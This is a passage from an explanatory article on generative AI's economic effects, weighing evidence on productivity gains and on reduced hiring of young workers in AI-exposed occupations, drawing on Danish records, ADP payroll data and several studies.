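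A direct test would need data on firms' output, but the Danish company accounts the researchers had ended in 2022, before the tools had spread. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which many firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. The survey measured firms' perceptions, and a manager may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%. The Danish records end before coding agents became common, so they provide little evidence about the effects of current tools.

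In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A common explanation for this kind of gap, known as the productivity J-curve, is that firms first have to spend time on training and reorganising work. Those hours count as an input straight away, while the benefits come later, so measured productivity can stall or even fall before it rises. The Danish findings fit this account, but so far they would look much the same if the benefits never came.

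Forecasts for the whole economy vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and equipment cannot explain. National statistics cannot easily show which forecast is right, because an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

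### If new workers gain most, why are firms hiring fewer young people?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They found no sign of widespread job losses, but between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

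AI can help new workers most and still lead employers to hire fewer of them. Suppose a call centre must solve 1,000 problems a day and each newcomer solves 20, so it needs 50 newcomers. If AI lets each of them solve 26, it needs only 39. The centre would hire more than 50 newcomers only if lower costs brought in enough extra business. An employer may also give a routine task to AI and stop hiring beginners to do it, so that no newcomers are left to benefit from the tool.

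The payroll data partly support this. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and not where they mostly worked through tasks with its help. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. However, they group workers by age, not tenure, so a 45-year-old who started last month counts as an older worker.

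There are several other explanations:

- **The pandemic boom.** Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020, so part of the later decline was a return to normal. By late 2022 they were back at their earlier position relative to other jobs, and the gap has kept widening since.
- **Interest rates.** Higher rates from March 2022 may have discouraged hiring. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the result, although that measure may not capture office work well.
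- **Remote work.** Firms may find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring, but in the payroll data the link largely remained.
- **Education.** Many exposed jobs require a degree. After adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI is replacing what they learned at university.

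The size of the gap also depends on the data set. In the payroll sample, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. The payroll sample contains too many large firms to represent the whole country. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young people for exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

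Humlum and Vestergaard provide the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the decline among young workers. They found a similar decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots were directly replacing beginners, the workplaces that encouraged their use should have cut back more. The comparison would miss an effect that was equal across employers, which could happen if firms without AI also delayed hiring because they expected to adopt it soon.
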